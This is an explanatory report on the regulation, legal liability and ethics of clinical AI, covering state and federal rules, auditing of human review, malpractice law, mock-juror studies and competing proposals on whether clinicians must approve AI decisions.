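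Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, published a draft of the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October and took comments until 1 December. Under the draft, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Payment could spread autonomous tools as much as authorisation does, since a clinic has little reason to buy a product that brings in no revenue. Paying per use, however, would also give clinics a reason to use the tools on patients who don't need them. The test would be much more informative if Medicare required makers to report errors and patients' outcomes in return for payment.

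### Laws that reserve the decision for a person

Some states require people to make certain judgements, however accurate the software is. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI when deciding whether care is medically necessary. *The AI Landscape* (Padmanabhan, Xavier and colleagues, 2024) explains that only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, but an insurer can still use it to speed up approvals. This resembles selective review, because a human decides the cases in which a mistake could leave a patient without treatment.

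Illinois went further in August 2025, barring AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. An AI coach like Grow Therapy's might be illegal there if the state considered its conversations therapeutic.

Compliance with the Illinois ban on AI therapists is fairly easy to check. An inspector can open an app, describe symptoms of depression and see whether the app tries to treat them. It is much harder to check what a therapist does with a draft plan in private.

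California's law has the same problem, because a doctor's signature on a denial does not show that the doctor considered the case. If 5% of an insurer's denials had no doctor's signature, an auditor who read 60 randomly chosen denials would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one unsigned. The same audit would not detect doctors who signed every denial without reading the records.

The auditor could use computer logs to check how quickly doctors sign denials and whether they open the patients' files. A doctor who signs 300 denials in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each, including breaks. The auditor could also compare the doctors' decisions with the results of appeals. If doctors upheld 999 of every 1,000 denials that the software proposed, but patients won 40% of their appeals, the doctors would probably be missing many mistakes. This comparison is imperfect because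 patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

The most direct test would be to add requests that independent doctors had already judged to the insurer's usual ones, and have the software wrongly recommend denying some of them. This would measure how often the insurer catches wrong recommendations, as planted errors do in a hospital. It would require the insurer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it, and a way to avoid affecting real patients.

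A disclosure law can also encourage superficial review. California's AB 3030 requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A clinic can avoid the notice by having a professional glance at each message, which leaves the patient with no warning and little added protection.

### Approval first, or faster release with monitoring

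The FDA asks in its paper whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which makes its money helping companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before its first sale. Monitoring continues as the software and its patients change, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

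A study can miss a rare error that will happen many times in routine use. Suppose a product makes a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 uses. A study of 1,000 patients has only an 18% chance of including even one such mistake. If clinicians then use the product 200,000 times a year, it will make about 40 such mistakes annually.

But monitoring has to find those mistakes, and until it does, 40 patients a year are exposed to them. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1% of uses would see one dangerous mistake every two and a half years on average. Closer review of high-risk cases would find more, as would software that looks for signs of mistakes. The FDA asks whether AI could do some of the supervising, which would make it possible to check every case, though a supervising LLM may miss mistakes for the same reasons the supervised one makes them.

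The trade protects patients only if the monitoring is compulsory, which many in the industry oppose. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA asked about measuring AI devices' real-world performance, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it. Device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules instead of introducing universal monitoring requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* quotes a commenter who objected that an earlier FDA draft guidance encouraged monitoring without requiring it.

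The FDA may also lack the legal authority and staff to monitor AI devices after sale. Lenz thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new powers. She adds that the FDA has previously said data collected after sale could make up for uncertainty about a device's effectiveness, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, cites former FDA commissioner Robert Califf's view that the agency can't oversee AI after release on its own. Coleman would keep the review before sale and add inspections of devices whose consistency is in doubt. That would cost less than monitoring every device, but the FDA would need some routine data to know which ones to inspect.

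Faster release makes most sense for products whose mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, and only if the FDA can enforce the monitoring. It could grant an authorisation that expires after a year unless the maker submits results from an agreed number of independently reviewed cases. The maker would then have to act to keep the product on sale, whereas under a normal authorisation the product stays on sale until the FDA has gathered enough evidence to remove it. For software that starts stroke treatment or clears patients whom nobody else will examine, monitoring would often detect a mistake too late to help the patient, so the maker has to provide the stronger evidence before sale.

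## Who is legally responsible and how that changes review

Regulators mostly try to prevent harm, while courts decide afterwards who must pay for it. Few court decisions deal with clinical AI, so lawyers mostly apply older rules about careless doctors and defective products. These rules affect review before anyone sues, because a radiologist may stop dismissing AI alarms if she expects a jury to blame her for dismissing one.

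### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually claims negligence. In the US, the patient must show that four things are each more likely than not: the doctor owed the patient a duty, fell below the standard of care, injured the patient by doing so, and caused losses that money can compensate. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances. A radiologist who misses a faint bleed has not been negligent if careful radiologists would usually have missed it too.

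The standard of care changes with medical practice, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests it may come to include the use of AI. Once most hospitals have an AI bleed detector, a patient could argue that a hospital without one was careless. The AMA has therefore asked what liability doctors might face for not using AI as well as for using it.

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by installing a tool it never tested or by giving reviewers too little time.

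Product liability law holds makers responsible for harm caused by defective products. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Software fits these categories awkwardly. Every copy is the same, so manufacturing faults are rare. To prove a design defect, a patient often has to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult without access to the model. A missed bleed is also weak evidence of a defect if the maker said its product finds only 90% of bleeds.

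Two further rules limit makers' liability in the US. In many states, a maker that has adequately warned the doctor does not have to warn the patient. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices with full premarket approval, but most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which gives much less protection. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A revised European Union directive explicitly treats it as one and applies to software sold after 9 December 2026.

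### When the clinician approved, overrode or never saw the output

Suppose software drafts an order for a dose ten times too high and a doctor signs it. The doctor can't escape liability just by blaming the software, because a careful doctor would probably have noticed the error. The patient can also sue the hospital and the developer, and the doctor, hospital and developer may argue about how much each should pay. The claim against the doctor is much weaker if the error was hard to spot, for instance because the software used an outdated test result that the doctor could not see.

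Suppose the software flags a bleed, but the radiologist decides that it is calcium and reports a clean scan. If there was a bleed, the software was right, so the patient has little reason to sue its maker. The radiologist may still have acted reasonably, since many flags are false. But the patient's lawyer can use the flag as a dated record that the radiologist was warned of the bleed while it could still be treated.

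A doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI can share legal liability with the company that supplied it, but a doctor who rejects right advice may have only her employer to share it with, even if the patient suffers the same injury.

If no clinician saw the output, no clinician made a careless decision about that patient, so the patient has to claim that the product was defective or that someone was careless in choosing, installing or supervising it. Some cases are harder to classify. In the later phases of Utah's prescription pilot, for example, a patient could still sue the named prescriber of a renewal, even if that clinician had never read it. Triage software can also give a patient's case too low a priority without the treating doctor's knowledge (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

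### What mock jurors decided

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked 652 adults to judge an invented malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Different participants read different versions. The percentages siding with the patient come from Nonalgorithmic. The last column shows how often at least seven of 12 randomly chosen jurors would start out on the patient's side if those percentages held for real jurors.

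| What participants read | Sided with the patient | Chance of a majority among 12 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 56% |
| AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% | 92% |
| AI had flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 36% |

The flag made participants much more likely to blame the radiologist, and information about false alarms removed the effect. The fall from 56.3% to 48.8% may be due to chance, because it is well within the margin of error if about 130 people read each version. The rise from 56.3% to 72.9% is outside that margin.

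*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a similar result for a second hypothetical case, in which a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient. In both cases, they were more lenient if the AI had also missed the problem.

Participants who heard about the false alarms may have excused the radiologist too readily. One product in the Stockholm study of bleed detectors had almost the same false alarm rate. Only 4.5% of all scans in that study showed a bleed, compared with 51% of the scans the product flagged. Such a flag is a good reason to look again, even though it is wrong about half the time.

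Lawyers can also choose which error rate to present. With the same Stockholm product, the radiologist's lawyer could correctly tell the jury that half of its alarms are false, and the patient's lawyer could reply, also correctly, that it raises a false alarm on fewer than 3% of scans without a bleed.

In a second study by Bernstein and his colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag. The figure was 53% for a radiologist who had also read it before seeing the flag.

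Because participants read different versions of the same case, these studies are good evidence that the AI's flag changes how people assign blame, but they don't reliably show how often patients would win. Participants read a summary, while real jurors hear rival experts, watch the doctor testify and discuss the case before deciding. That discussion could weaken the flag's effect, or strengthen it if the initial majority usually prevails. Most malpractice claims also end without a trial, although lawyers' expectations about juries influence the settlements.

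In all of these cases, the radiologist had missed a real problem, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who harmed a patient by acting on a false alarm. A doctor deciding whether to trust a flag needs to compare both risks.

### Why a reviewer might follow advice she doubts

Suppose a radiologist is sure that certain flags are false, and she is right 199 times out of 200. If she orders another scan each time, the hospital will do 200 scans to find one bleed. She could be sued for missing that bleed, while patients and insurers pay for the other 199 scans. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine because extra tests raise costs and make patients anxious.

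Fear of lawsuits could also make reviewers less willing to overrule the AI, and whether this adds or removes errors depends on how accurate the AI is. The reviewer described earlier catches 60% of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its right answers. If fear of being sued halves both rates and the AI is wrong in 10% of 10,000 cases, errors after review rise from 670 to 835. If the AI is wrong in only 2%, they fall from 374 to 287, because the reviewer was introducing more errors than they corrected. But jurors who blame doctors for overriding an AI regardless of its accuracy discourage overrides of bad tools as much as good ones.

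Doctors can also protect themselves by recording why they rejected an AI flag. A note such as "calcium in the choroid plexus, unchanged since last year's scan" helps in court and shows the hospital what the software gets wrong. A stock phrase such as "AI output reviewed" takes one click but is less useful for both purposes. A hospital that counts such phrases as evidence of review will overestimate how carefully its doctors check the software's output.

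The second juror study gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's output. This need not take much longer if they look again only at flagged scans, which were about one in 18 with the Stockholm product. However, triage software moves flagged scans up the queue, so a radiologist may guess before opening a scan that it has a flag. The order that looks best to jurors may also not be the most accurate. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did at least as well as those who first assessed the case themselves.

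### Why a developer might want a doctor's signature

Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Other courts may decide differently. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms in society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

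Contracts can also change who pays when a patient sues. Under an indemnification clause, a hospital may agree to pay the developer's legal costs and any damages the developer owes.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins noted in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology.

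A developer gains this protection whether the doctor spends five minutes on a case or five seconds, and the hospital saves more money if she spends five seconds. Both benefit from a quick signature as long as nothing goes wrong, while the doctor takes on a legal risk that she has too little time to reduce. The hospital has some reason to be careful, since it may have to pay for her mistakes, but a developer with a strong contract has less reason to be.

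### Three proposals for dividing responsibility

US states considered more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, according to Tanner. Many states introduced bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reported in its second-quarter edition that none had passed that year. These three proposals would place responsibility on different people:

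| Proposal | If a doctor follows wrong advice | If the AI acts before any review |
|---|---|---|
| AMA policy | The developer or vendor, and possibly a hospital that required the tool, provided the doctor used it as intended | The same |
| Utah's draft law | Usually not the doctor, if the error was not reasonably detectable; the hospital and developer have no such protection | Anyone who controls the system |
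| Model bills that license AI services | Usually the doctor, as now | The licensed company |

### The AMA's framework

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate duties. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), its main argument is that doctors should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when they don't control how others build and install it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses.

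In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that resulted.

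The AMA has a good case where doctors can't see the problem. A doctor can't correct a triage score she never sees, and she may have no way of knowing that a sensible-looking recommendation rests on incomplete laboratory results. Existing rules sometimes expect too much of individual doctors. The AMA opposed a federal anti-discrimination rule that, in its final form, requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is badly placed to notice that software works less well for a whole group.

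The proposed protection is hard to judge because it applies only when a doctor uses the product "as intended". Most advisory products are intended for doctors who check the output. If approving a wrong answer without checking it does not count as intended use, the law would protect few of the doctors who need it, but if it does count, the law would remove one of their reasons to check. The rule on required products has a similar problem, because a hospital could make a tool optional and then set a workload that no one can manage without it.

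Patients could also lose out, because proving that software is defective can be harder than proving that a doctor was careless. The AMA represents doctors and wants to limit their liability. It says liability makes them hesitate to adopt AI. But a speaker on an AMA panel, quoted in Medical Economics, said that physicians using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The speaker also wanted developers to disclose what their tools can't do.

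### Utah's draft law

Under Utah's draft, a clinician would not be negligent merely for using AI or for declining to use it. If she relied on a wrong output, the court would presume that she took reasonable care, unless the system gave a sign that should have alerted her to the mistake. The patient could rebut this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. Nonalgorithmic points out that juries would have to decide case by case what that standard means.

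It could be difficult to decide whether an error was reasonably detectable. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists corrected only 45.5% of the AI's wrong suggestions. The presumption would protect many doctors who deferred to the AI if an error counts as reasonably detectable only when most experts would catch it, but very few if jurors look at the mammogram already knowing where the cancer is and decide that anyone could have seen it.

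The presumption could also discourage developers from showing doctors useful warnings. Suppose one product displays only a diagnosis, while another adds a red light when the diagnosis is doubtful. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis despite the red light is more likely to lose the presumption than a doctor using the first product. Doctors and their insurers might then prefer the first product, even if the second is safer. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the presumption depend on whether the product provides the information a reviewer needs.

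The presumption also protects only clinicians who act on the AI's output. A clinician who overrides it has no similar protection except the rule that not using AI isn't negligent in itself. Mock jurors already blame doctors more for rejecting a correct flag, so the draft would give doctors another reason to agree with the software.

For systems that act before a clinician reviews their output, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. Those in control include the developer and anyone else with the authority or practical ability to deploy, configure or restrict the system. Nonalgorithmic notes that this may include a hospital that configures the system. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them. No temporary agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability.

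This rule is good for patients because they would not have to work out which company caused the error before being paid. If a court awarded $2 million and a developer that was 80% to blame had gone bankrupt, the hospital would owe the full $2 million. Hospitals may reasonably object to paying for faults in a model they can't inspect. They could demand proof of insurance from developers or avoid small companies altogether.

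Hospitals would also remain liable for careless monitoring, which gives them a reason to measure how often their reviewers catch errors. But poor results could help a patient's lawsuit if the hospital did nothing about them. Some states keep certain hospital quality reviews out of court to encourage candour. A similar rule for tests that check whether reviewers catch planted errors might make hospitals more willing to run them.

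### Licensing AI services as providers

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US think tank, would create a new kind of licensed health care provider. The company that runs the AI would hold the licence. It would owe patients a professional duty of care, and courts would compare its service with what a reasonable human in the same specialty would have done. It would also need malpractice insurance similar to a human specialist's, a bond of at least $50,000 and a medical director. The director would not be automatically liable for the AI's outputs.

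A member of ALEC, a US organisation that circulates model laws among state legislators, has submitted a draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, with much the same text. It becomes official ALEC policy only if the legislators on the group's board approve it.

These bills would give patients a clear defendant when no doctor was involved. They would change little for most tools that advise doctors, because they exempt software that only informs a professional's own judgement. A company could still add a doctor's signature to its product to avoid the licence, the insurance and the duty to the patient.

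The insurance requirement may be too low for software. The Cicero Institute gives the example of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, though it says cover should reflect the number of patients. A faulty update could injure far more patients in a day than a careless doctor could. A $3 million policy would cover only three of ten $1 million claims.

New licensees would spend about two years in a supervised trial period. During that time, the bill would cap damages for losses such as pain and disability at an amount each state chooses, unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. Lost earnings and medical costs would have no cap. The cap is meant to attract companies, but it would apply when the least is known about a system's safety. It would also hurt children and retired people most, because they have few lost earnings to claim.

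Comparing each AI decision with what a careful doctor would have done could discourage companies from offering some systems that are safer overall. Suppose doctors would make 50 harmful errors in 10,000 cases and an AI makes 20, ten of which no careful doctor would have made. The company may have to pay for those ten and gets no credit for the errors its system avoided. But a court can't answer an injured patient's claim by saying that other patients did better, and a company whose system prevents enough harm should be able to include the cost of claims in its price.

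In *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, the AMA opposes the idea of AI as a doctor. The model bills would instead license a company to provide a clinical service, but the AMA's concern still has some force because that service could diagnose patients and prescribe most drugs without a doctor. Doctors also have an economic interest in preventing this, and the Cicero Institute's bill explicitly states that regulation should not protect them from competition.

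The bill would make it hard for a state to tighten the rules later. A rule that significantly restricted what AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a safety risk. Other licensing boards could not restrict doctors' use of a licensed service. If the state missed the deadline for deciding on an application, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days, once it had sworn that it met the minimum requirements.

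A patient might also struggle to prove what went wrong. The company would have to keep a copy of each version of its system for only two years, although malpractice deadlines can run longer, especially for injured children. By contrast, the bill requires insurance to continue for a year beyond the state's deadline for suing. The company also wouldn't have to keep copies of parts it can't access, such as another firm's LLM. If that LLM produced the error, neither the patient's experts nor the company's may be able to rerun the case.

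## The ethics of advising and deciding

A court can decide who pays for an injury without settling who was to blame, whether the patient agreed to let software choose her treatment, or whether anyone asked what she wanted. The answers to those questions depend on whether the tool advises or decides, even when the recommendation is the same.

Suppose a 74-year-old violin maker has multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Software ranks two treatments for her. The stronger one would probably keep her alive longer, but it often damages the nerves in the hands. If the software only advises, her oncologist reads the ranking, talks to her and orders the drugs. If it decides, it explains its choice to her and, if she agrees, orders the drugs without a clinician judging her case. She can refuse treatment either way.

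| Question | Advising tool | Deciding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable? | The oncologist for his choice, and the hospital and developer for what he could not check | The hospital and developer, since no clinician judged the case |
| What has the patient agreed to? | The treatment, perhaps without knowing that software ranked it | The treatment and, if someone told her, letting software choose it |
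| Whose values set the ranking? | The developer's at first, though she and the oncologist can depart from it | The developer's, unless the software asks about hers |
| Who bears the errors? | The patient, though the oncologist may notice in time | The patient, who may be the only person able to notice |

Many systems fall between advising and deciding. In a 2021 primer on the ethics of AI-based decision support in the clinic, Matthias Braun and colleagues distinguished conventional support, integrative support and full automation. They argued that such systems change how clinicians and patients deal with each other, which affects trust, transparency and responsibility. An oncologist can make the final decision and still begin the appointment with the software's first choice instead of asking a patient who makes violins about her work.

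### Blame without the power to check

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a harm only if he had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. Suppose the software misreads a patient's genetic test and recommends a drug that can't work for that patient, and the oncologist orders it. He has the authority to refuse, but if finding the mistake would take two hours and the hospital gives him fifteen minutes, he has little control over the harm.

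People may blame him anyway, because his name is on the order. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued from aviation and nuclear accidents that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

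A doctor who regularly approves orders he knows he can't check is partly responsible for any harm that results, much as a driver who sets off exhausted is responsible for a crash that happens while he is asleep. The comparison holds only if the doctor had a choice. If he reported the problem and his managers still kept appointments at fifteen minutes, they had more control over the error than he did.

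How much a clinician is to blame also depends, as in negligence law, on whether careful colleagues would have caught the mistake with the same time and information. If hardly any would have, blaming the clinician mostly punishes them for being on duty that day.

### When nobody seems to deserve blame

A deciding tool protects the oncologist from unfair blame, but it may leave nobody who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the makers of a machine that learns can't always predict what it will do, so they lack the control that blame requires. In the violin maker's case, the developer may have tested the software properly and the hospital may have followed every instruction, and neither could have foreseen this particular mistake.

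Gaps in responsibility can be smaller than they look. A developer who knows that 2% of recommendations are wrong can't say which patients will get them, but can expect about 200 in every 10,000. Whoever decided to release the software knowing this owes those patients a justification. If the justification is good, perhaps nobody deserves blame for an individual injury. Medicine already accepts this when a well-tested drug causes a rare side effect. Even when nobody is to blame, the patient can reasonably expect an explanation, treatment for the injury, compensation and an effort to prevent a repeat.

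Another reply is to design systems so that people stay in control of them in a way that matters morally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed this idea in response to the debate about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation.
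- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

Software that ranks treatments only by survival fails the tracking condition for the violin maker, because nothing she says about her hands can change the ranking. An oncologist's signature doesn't fix this if he never asks her about her hands. The tracing condition fails if neither the developer's engineers nor the oncologist understands both the model and the clinic.

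A deciding tool could meet both conditions if it asked about her hands and a medical director understood its limits and took responsibility for it. Meaningful human control therefore doesn't always require a person to approve each case. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person does not ensure effective control, particularly over systems that work at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

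People can take on responsibilities before anything goes wrong, as well as being blamed afterwards. The developer can be responsible for finding out which patients the software fails and telling hospitals promptly. The hospital can be responsible for giving oncologists enough time, keeping records and contacting patients after an error. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, asks whether the clinician, developer or institution is responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient, and concludes that stable professional norms do not yet exist. Assigning duties in advance would make it easier to decide who is to blame in many cases. If the developer learned that its software misread the genetic test and waited three months to warn anyone, most people would readily blame it.

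Accountability works only if someone can reconstruct what happened. Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, wrote to Utah's AI office that patients may struggle to get adequate records or find out who is accountable, while some vendors have contracts that protect them. It wants medical boards to require records of what information a system used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded.

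### The argument that mandatory approval harms patients

A rule that a clinician must approve every AI decision may seem the cautious choice, but it can also injure people. The argument against it has four premises:

1. For some decisions, AI alone produces better results for patients than a clinician who reviews its output.
2. Mandatory approval denies patients those better results.
3. A rule that makes patients' health worse needs a strong justification.
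4. No other benefit of approval is large enough to justify the harm.

If all four are true, approval should not be mandatory for those decisions. Even if review improves accuracy, the delay it causes can be reason enough not to require it. Suppose review delays treatment by a week, which seriously harms one patient in 400, while the reviewer prevents serious harm to one in 1,000. Among 10,000 patients, mandatory review would seriously harm 25 and protect ten.

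A JAMA essay of August 2026 argues that once AI consistently outperforms humans working alone, it also outperforms humans working with AI. The essay concludes that people who step in to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse. It applies this argument to five tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The essay's opening appears in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*.

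The first premise is plausible for some tasks. In the earlier example of an AI that is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, review raised errors from 200 to 374. In a Harvard study reported by Fortune (2026), physicians who graded diagnoses without knowing their source favoured the AI's. But *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that studies of complex reasoning do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

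In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the essay, Ranji objects that much of the evidence measures steps in care instead of patients' health. He warns that hospitals have often improved a measurable step without improving care, and gives the Kenyan trial of AI Consult as an example. He wants direct comparisons of outcomes, patients' experience and unintended harms before AI replaces clinicians. His demand is fair, but it applies to mandatory approval too, since few studies show that a clinician's review improves patients' health.

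Accuracy can also be hard to define. According to Gitau, a myeloma diagnosis requires abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the cells in the marrow, and experts disagree about which borderline cells to count. If a sample has 500 cells, one expert might count 48 plasma cells (9.6%) and another 52 (10.4%). Software that agrees with the second expert is wrong by the first expert's standard. If its developers trained it on the majority view, it may give a confident answer that hides the disagreement.

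The right treatment also depends on what the patient wants. A treatment that follows the guidelines may be wrong for a violin maker who would give up several months of life to keep the use of her hands. Until someone establishes what she wants, no study can show whether the AI or the oncologist chose better.

### Reasons to require approval anyway

Even if AI alone is more accurate, a doctor's approval gives the patient someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. Whether that justifies requiring approval depends on how much harm the requirement causes. In the example with a 2% error rate, review causes 174 additional errors per 10,000 cases. It would be hard to tell those patients that they received the wrong treatment so that somebody could be accountable. A hospital can instead name a doctor to explain decisions and investigate errors without approving each case, though this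 doctor may know less about a patient than an oncologist who had met her.

A stronger reason to require human approval is that a few errors may be catastrophic, such as an order for ten times the safe dose of chemotherapy. This supports approval only for decisions that could kill someone, and only if reviewers can spot the fatal mistakes. Even then, a fixed dose limit in the pharmacy's software might catch a tenfold error more reliably than a tired doctor would.

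The same software can also repeat a mistake in every hospital that uses it. Suppose doctors treat 10,000 patients a year and make the wrong choice for 500 of them. For the same patients, an AI makes 200 wrong choices in a normal year, but each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that makes half its choices wrong. The AI averages 248 errors a year, about half the doctors' total, but makes 5,000 in a bad year. The chance of a bad year would have to exceed about 6% before the AI made more errors on average than the doctors.

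People may reasonably prefer to avoid the bad year even at the cost of more errors on average, but approving every case is only one way to limit it. Testing updates, releasing them to one hospital first and checking a daily sample could all reveal a fault that affects half of patients, but they are much less likely to reveal one that affects only people with a rare gene variant. Different oncologists would probably treat such patients in different ways, and some would get it right. But if every hospital uses the same software, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same mistake.

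Finally, patients may have a claim to a human judgement, whether or not it is more accurate. The violin maker may want to discuss her future with someone who understands what losing her work would mean and has to look at her while giving his reasons. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. *Impacts of Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes the hope that the time saved by decision support systems will allow more empathy, and the fear that the systems will undermine trust.

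If the claim to a human judgement belongs to the patient, however, she should be able to give it up. Some patients might prefer the software because it is faster, or because doctors have dismissed their symptoms before. Requiring human approval overrides their preference to protect that of patients who want a human decision. A right to a human decision protects both preferences, as long as patients know they have it and can afford to use it.

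These replies do not refute the accuracy argument where studies of patients' health have shown that review does harm. They show that average accuracy alone does not settle the matter. The argument's first premise also remains unproven for a choice like the violin maker's.

### Where doctors, patient advocates and supporters of autonomy stand

At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The American College of Physicians took a similar position in 2024 (Medical Xpress, 2024, *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it*). The AMA's August framework is more flexible about who does what, since it does not aim to preserve every task physicians now perform. In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence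 (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). That wording seems to allow AI some authority if the evidence is good enough, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban on autonomous decisions.

AMA chief executive John Whyte rejects the JAMA essay's conclusion in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He questions whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine, and doubts that people with chest pain want an LLM to treat them. Neither point is evidence that patients do better when a doctor approves the LLM's decisions, though he may be right about both. Someone with chest pain might accept whichever option starts the right treatment soonest.

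Public Citizen wants diagnosis, treatment recommendations and prescribing to remain attributable to a clinician who meaningfully reviews the patient's circumstances. It backed the medical board's request to suspend Utah's prescription pilot. It also wants oversight to be "substantive, not symbolic", with records of when clinicians reject or override an AI output. Its worry about rubber-stamping is well founded, but if reviewers often can't catch errors, requiring a clinician to review every decision may produce more symbolic oversight.

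Supporters of autonomy reply that delay also harms people. The Cicero Institute describes doctor shortages and long waits as present harms, and says that delaying a solution is a choice to maintain them. That is true if the solution works, but releasing a harmful system is also a choice, and sick people with no doctor may be the least able to recover from its mistakes.

Both sides have something to gain. The AMA represents people whose work AI might replace. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* lists the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla among the JAMA essay's authors, along with the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. These interests are a reason to check the evidence each side cites, though they don't show that either is wrong.

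### Whose values rank the treatments

A treatment ranking contains a judgement about what matters, even if nobody wrote it down. Suppose the stronger treatment would give the violin maker five years, two of them with numb and painful hands. The gentler one would give her four and a half years, half a year of it with those symptoms. Let *w* be the value to her of a year with damaged hands, where a year without them counts as 1:

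stronger treatment = 3 + 2*w*

gentler treatment = 4 + 0.5*w*

The stronger treatment is better for her only if *w* is more than about 0.67. If she puts it at 0.4, the gentler treatment scores higher, 4.2 to 3.8. A retired teacher with the same disease might put it at 0.9, in which case the stronger treatment scores higher, 4.8 to 4.45. Software that ranks treatments by survival alone treats *w* as 1 for everyone.

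In 2019, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall examined this problem using IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example. She argued that if a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine could return to the paternalism of doctors who decided what was best without asking the patient. She proposed "value-flexible" AI that adapts its ranking of treatments to each patient's goals and helps the doctor discuss those goals with the patient.

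Value-flexible software would be difficult to build. Few people know their own *w*, and their answers can change with the wording of the question or after a week of treatment. An oncologist can notice that a patient is agreeing only to please her daughter, while software might record the answer as the patient's preference. But oncologists have hidden values too, and a hurried one may never ask the patient about her hands, whereas software could at least present the question to every patient.

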